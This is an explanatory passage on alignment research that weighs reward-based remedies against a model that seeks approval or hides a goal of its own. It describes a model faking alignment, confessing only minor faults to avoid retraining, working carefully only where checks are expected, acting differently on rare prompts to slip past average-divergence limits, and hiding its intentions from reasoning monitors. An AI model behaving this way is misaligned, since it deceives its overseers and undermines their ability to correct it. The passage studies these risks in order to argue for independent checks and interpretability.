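Most of these remedies change which outputs earn a reward and assume the network will change in response. That assumption is reasonable if the network is a collection of habits. For example, if long answers stop earning extra points, further training weakens the habit of writing them.

A system that aims at approval also responds to better verdicts, and may do so without retraining if it learns about them. It would have a reason to confess, since honest confessions earn a reward. But it may work carefully only where it expects a check, so unpredictable checks matter more for it than for a system that only has trained habits. Removing known biases from the judge protects less against such a system, because it can look for errors in the judge that nobody has thought of yet.

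If a system seeks approval as a means to another goal, changing the rewards may no longer change that goal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, explains that once a model pretends to share its developers' aims, it already produces the outcomes that training rewards, so training on outcomes has nothing left to correct. Inoculation prompting might make such a goal less likely to develop, but there is little reason to expect it to remove one that already exists. A system that thinks a full confession would lead to retraining might confess to small faults and keep quiet about its goal.

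Limits on average distance also provide little protection against a system that changes its behaviour only when a rare opportunity arises. If it behaves completely differently on one prompt in 100,000, adding 20 units of KL divergence on that prompt, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0002. Methods that estimate the worst case from the starting policy's outputs have a similar weakness if the opportunity never arose in those outputs.

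Independent checks of the work itself are useful whether or not the system has a goal of its own. A test that detects a fault will detect it even if the model wrote the fault deliberately, and a person can reject the program without knowing why it is faulty. These checks limit the damage but don't change the model's goal. The Anthropic essay also recommends restricting what a model could sabotage, in case attempts to align it fail.

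Evidence about how the system reached its answer becomes more valuable in this case. According to the essay, the misaligned behaviour developers have found so far has been easy to detect, partly because models wrote their intentions in their reasoning. The author expects later models to hide such intentions better, so they put more hope in examining a network's internal activity. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at not thinking about the test.
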